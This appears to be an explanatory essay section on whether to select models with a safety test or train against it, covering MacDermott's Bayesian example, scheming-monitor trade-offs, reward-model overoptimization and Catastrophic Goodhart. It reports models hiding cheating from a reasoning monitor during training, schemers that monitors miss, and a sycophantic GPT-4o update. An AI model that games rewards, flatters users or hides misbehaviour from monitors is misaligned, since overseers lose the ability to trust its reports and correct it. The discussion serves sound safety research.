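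Gröger and colleagues tested this explanation on nine other behaviors, such as answering in French, copying the input and applying a letter cipher. For each behavior, they trained a very small update, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity at each layer. They then varied the update's size and direction to see how much it could change before losing half its effect. This measures how wide a range of settings produces the behavior, although the settings are changes to internal activity rather than to weights.

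Random search found experts for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behavior. It found them for 17% of the combinations in the quarter with the widest range and for none in the quarter with the narrowest. The three behaviors with the narrowest ranges were answering in French, talking like a pirate and playing a grumpy critic. Random search found no experts for these in any of the 18 models, although the small trained updates moved the models toward all three.

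## Selecting with a test compared with training on it

Developers can use a safety test to reject finished models, or they can add it to the training loss, so that gradient updates change the weights until the model passes. Gradient descent can reach models that are too rare for selection to find, and some of those may pass the test without being safe. The two uses can apply the same number of bits to the test result and still produce very different shares of safe models.

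### Retraining until a model passes

Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that rejecting models with a misalignment test is very different from training on that test. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an overview of the debate, draws on his position among many others. In his example, a developer has a list of training ideas, and a model trained with a random idea from the list has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it really behaves as its developer wants. The test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones.

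Of 100 such models, 10 are aligned, and 9 of these pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 also pass. A developer who discards each model that fails and tries another idea until one passes will end up with an aligned model half the time. Since 18% of models pass, the developer tries 5.6 models on average and applies log₂(1/0.18), or 2.5 bits, of selection on the test result. The selection for alignment itself is 0.74 bits, the KL divergence from raising the aligned share from 10% to 50%.

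Training on the test can instead produce misaligned models that pass. MacDermott assumes that for every misaligned model that fails, there is another with almost the same weights that passes, and a penalty for failing can push the weights there. Every model then ends up passing, but the likely outcome is that only about 10% are aligned. Raising the pass rate from 18% to 100% takes at least 2.5 bits, so training applies at least as many bits to the test as rejection does, but none of them select for alignment. MacDermott presents the 10% only as likely because it depends on the path that gradient descent takes, while the 50% for rejection follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule.

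He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and pays the first who can. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to walk past looks up the translation.

Training more models doesn't change the 50% chance that a passing model is aligned. Of a thousand models, about 180 would pass, and half of those would be misaligned. A second test that is just as accurate and makes independent errors would raise the chance to 90%, but would require training 11 models on average, or 3.5 bits of selection. MacDermott also gives a less favorable case, in which 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. A passing model is then aligned about 2% of the time, and getting above 50% would take seven independent tests of that quality.

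### Where the example departs from practice

Several objections lower the 50% figure while accepting that rejection and training differ. One is that training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, because the same community thought of them and most runs differ in only a few settings. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and after two failures and a pass it is about 1%. A developer who keeps trying ideas until a model passes gets an aligned model 10% of the time, so rejection gains nothing. Defenders of the argument accept that retraining helps only if some ideas work and others don't.

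Developers also use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so the count also includes feedback bits. If their changes raise the share of misaligned models that pass from a tenth to half, and nothing else changes, the aligned share of passing models falls from 50% to 17%. MacDermott concedes that real validation works partly this way, but replies that developers overfit much less to a validation set than to training data. The Kaggle results support him for ordinary tests with many questions. They are less reassuring about a safety test that covers only one style of attack, as Anthropic's automated researchers found with prompt injection.

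A third departure is that developers often keep the highest-scoring model rather than any model that passes. Whether this helps depends on how scores vary. Suppose aligned and misaligned models' scores each follow a normal distribution, and 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones meet the original pass mark. If both groups' scores vary equally, raising the mark always increases the aligned share of passing models. But if misaligned models' scores vary three times as much, raising the mark increases that share to at most 56% before it starts to fall. At a mark that one model in 230 meets, which is 7.8 bits of selection, only 8% of passing models are aligned, a smaller share than random selection would give.

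A different kind of objection disputes the advice to keep the test out of training. Its starting point is that the odds of alignment after a pass have two factors:

odds after passing = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on the test can change both the odds that a model is aligned before the test and the ratio of pass rates. In MacDermott's example, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. If training on the test makes every model pass, the ratio falls to 1. Training still gives better odds than selection if it also raises the aligned share above 50%. Critics think this is possible if developers apply the test early, before a model can fake the right answers, and if the values it learns then persist. They add that neighboring weights don't settle the question, since the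 rest of the loss may already favor passing or failing.

Ordinary training losses also contain partial proxies for alignment, such as human ratings of answers. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, who argues that all training optimizes some proxy for the behavior developers want. If so, developers can't avoid training on proxies and have to decide which ones to hold back. Budget also matters, because a developer who can afford three full runs has only a 45% chance that at least one passes MacDermott's test.

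*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* calculates how much the models would have to improve through training. In its example, 30% of the models are aligned, 60% are schemers (misaligned models that deceive) that a monitor detects, and 10% are schemers that it misses. A perfect filter that removes the detected schemers exerts 1.3 bits of selection, raising the share of aligned models to 75% and the share of undetected schemers to 25%. A comment on the post points out that restarting training after each detection has exactly this effect if the runs are independent.

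MacDermott's example has the same property. Rejection reduces the misaligned share from 90% to 50%, but the share of models that are misaligned and pass the test rises from 9% to 50%. Rejection is an improvement if the developer would otherwise have released models that fail, but it may not be if the developer would have kept them under close control.

For training to leave the share of undetected schemers no higher than before, it must multiply the ratio of aligned models to undetected schemers by at least

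1 + (share of detected schemers / share of aligned models)

which is 3 in the example. The post's author sees little evidence that training would generalize that well, and would not train on the monitor in this case. To estimate the factor, developers could train on some monitors and measure the result with others, but this only works if the monitors fail independently.

The available experiments support both sides. In an OpenAI study, a monitor checked a model's written reasoning for cheating during training on coding tasks, and the model learned to cheat without making this obvious there. But *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports a few results suggesting that training on proxies may be safe when they are strong and diverse enough, and its author favors using some of these proxies.

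A test can lose accuracy even if it is never used in training. *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* describes preliminary experiments in which training one small model against one detector sometimes made a different, unused detector worse at distinguishing cheating from honest work. The samples were small and covered a single coding environment. Still, a developer who measured the 90% accuracy on earlier models can't assume it holds for models trained in a new way.

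### Best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning on the same proxy

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. MacDermott's argument implies that a pure pass mark is an exception, but experiments on language models' answers had shown several years earlier that best-of-*n* is not.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores, called gold scores, as the truth. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, by best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

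With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, in nats, the curves that fitted best were:

best-of-*n*: gain in gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. Under the fitted formulas, the gain from best-of-*n* peaks at a quarter of the divergence that would reduce it to zero, and the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at about 14% of the divergence that would do the same. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then checked its predictions for up to 60,000, which corresponds to a divergence of about 14.4 bits.

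Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues explain that some changes to a model add divergence without affecting the gold or proxy score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal. They advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. The results were much more alike when they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

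These results show that keeping only the candidate that scores highest on a poor proxy can lower true quality. They don't show that gradients are worse than selection for a given gain in proxy score. The results concern choices among answers, where drawing thousands of candidates takes little compute. A team choosing among trained models will usually apply far fewer bits of selection.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Independent noise can't explain the decline. If the proxy score equals true quality plus normally distributed luck, part of each gain is luck, as in the winner's curse, but true quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models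 to be capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that are.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that train on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality.

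Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data behind the proxy. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that

average gain in quality ≤ σ × √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *K* is the KL divergence in nats, *M* is the number of comparisons used to build the proxy, and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit of σ√(2*K*) applies to any method, so selection and gradients have the same ceiling at equal divergence. Best-of-16 with perfect scores comes close to it, with a gain of 1.77 standard deviations against a limit of 1.92.

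The term with *M* means that extra selection is useless once the proxy's data run out. With 1,000 comparisons and *p* = 1, the limit on the gain stops rising at 11 bits of selection. This limit grows with the square root of a logarithm, so doubling it requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Their formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak quality, but a plain logarithm of *M* fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They tried best-of-*n* and a mathematical idealization of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers. They didn't train a model on the proxy, so the experiment can't show whether gradient updates exploit errors that reweighting doesn't.

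### A large proxy gain from little divergence

Developers often penalize KL divergence from the original model during reinforcement learning, hoping that a model that stays close to it won't exploit the proxy's errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*.

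For example, suppose an error above *x* has probability 1/*x*³. One answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. If a modified model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy score rises by about 15 points. The KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × ln 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats

or 0.22 bits. The model could get the same 15 points from errors above a million by producing them once in 100,000 answers, and the divergence would be only about 0.0004 bits. True quality hardly changes in either case, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. With normally distributed errors, 0.15 nats could raise the average error by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

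By the log-count ceiling, best-of-*n* would need at least 10 million candidates, or 23 bits, to reproduce this result, because making a one-in-a-billion answer appear 1% of the time multiplies its probability by 10 million. The same change measures only 0.22 bits by KL divergence. Gradient descent isn't bound by the ceiling if it can reach those answers.

The small number of candidates protects selection here; discarding models gives no protection in itself. Kwa and colleagues also analyze selection with a pass mark. If errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails than quality does, then as the mark rises, the average quality of the candidates that pass falls back to that of a random pick. If the errors instead have sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality rises without limit.

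They found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. They also searched for strange inputs with very high rewards. A model that produced the highest-reward input they found 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, or 19 bits, and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so more extreme errors may exist.

Over-optimization can occur even when errors have light tails, if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this dependence explains the declines Gao and colleagues measured. In their example, errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only among candidates whose quality is within one standard deviation of the mean. Almost all the candidates that reach a very strict pass mark are then of ordinary quality, because far more reach it through a large error than through exceptional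 quality. When choosing among trained models, this dependence is probably a greater danger than heavy tails, because most benchmark scores have a maximum of 100%, which limits the size of their errors.

### Three entries to put beside the count

A bit count for a test needs three further entries: the criterion, the structure of its errors, and whether the optimizer could alter candidates or only discard them. For the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, they might look like this:

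| Entry | What to state | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The score that decided, and the property it stands for | Users' short-term reactions, as a sign of a better model |
| Error structure | How often good and bad candidates pass, and whether errors depend on quality or can be extreme | Not measured for sycophancy, which had no test of its own |
| What the optimizer could do | Discard candidates, redesign the recipe or change weights by gradient | Change weights, since a training reward used thumbs-up data, and then accept or reject the result |

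The last entry should cover every proxy closely related to the test, even if developers never trained on the test itself. Redesign needs a fuller description, including whether the engineers fixed the cause of a failure or only kept changes that raised the score.
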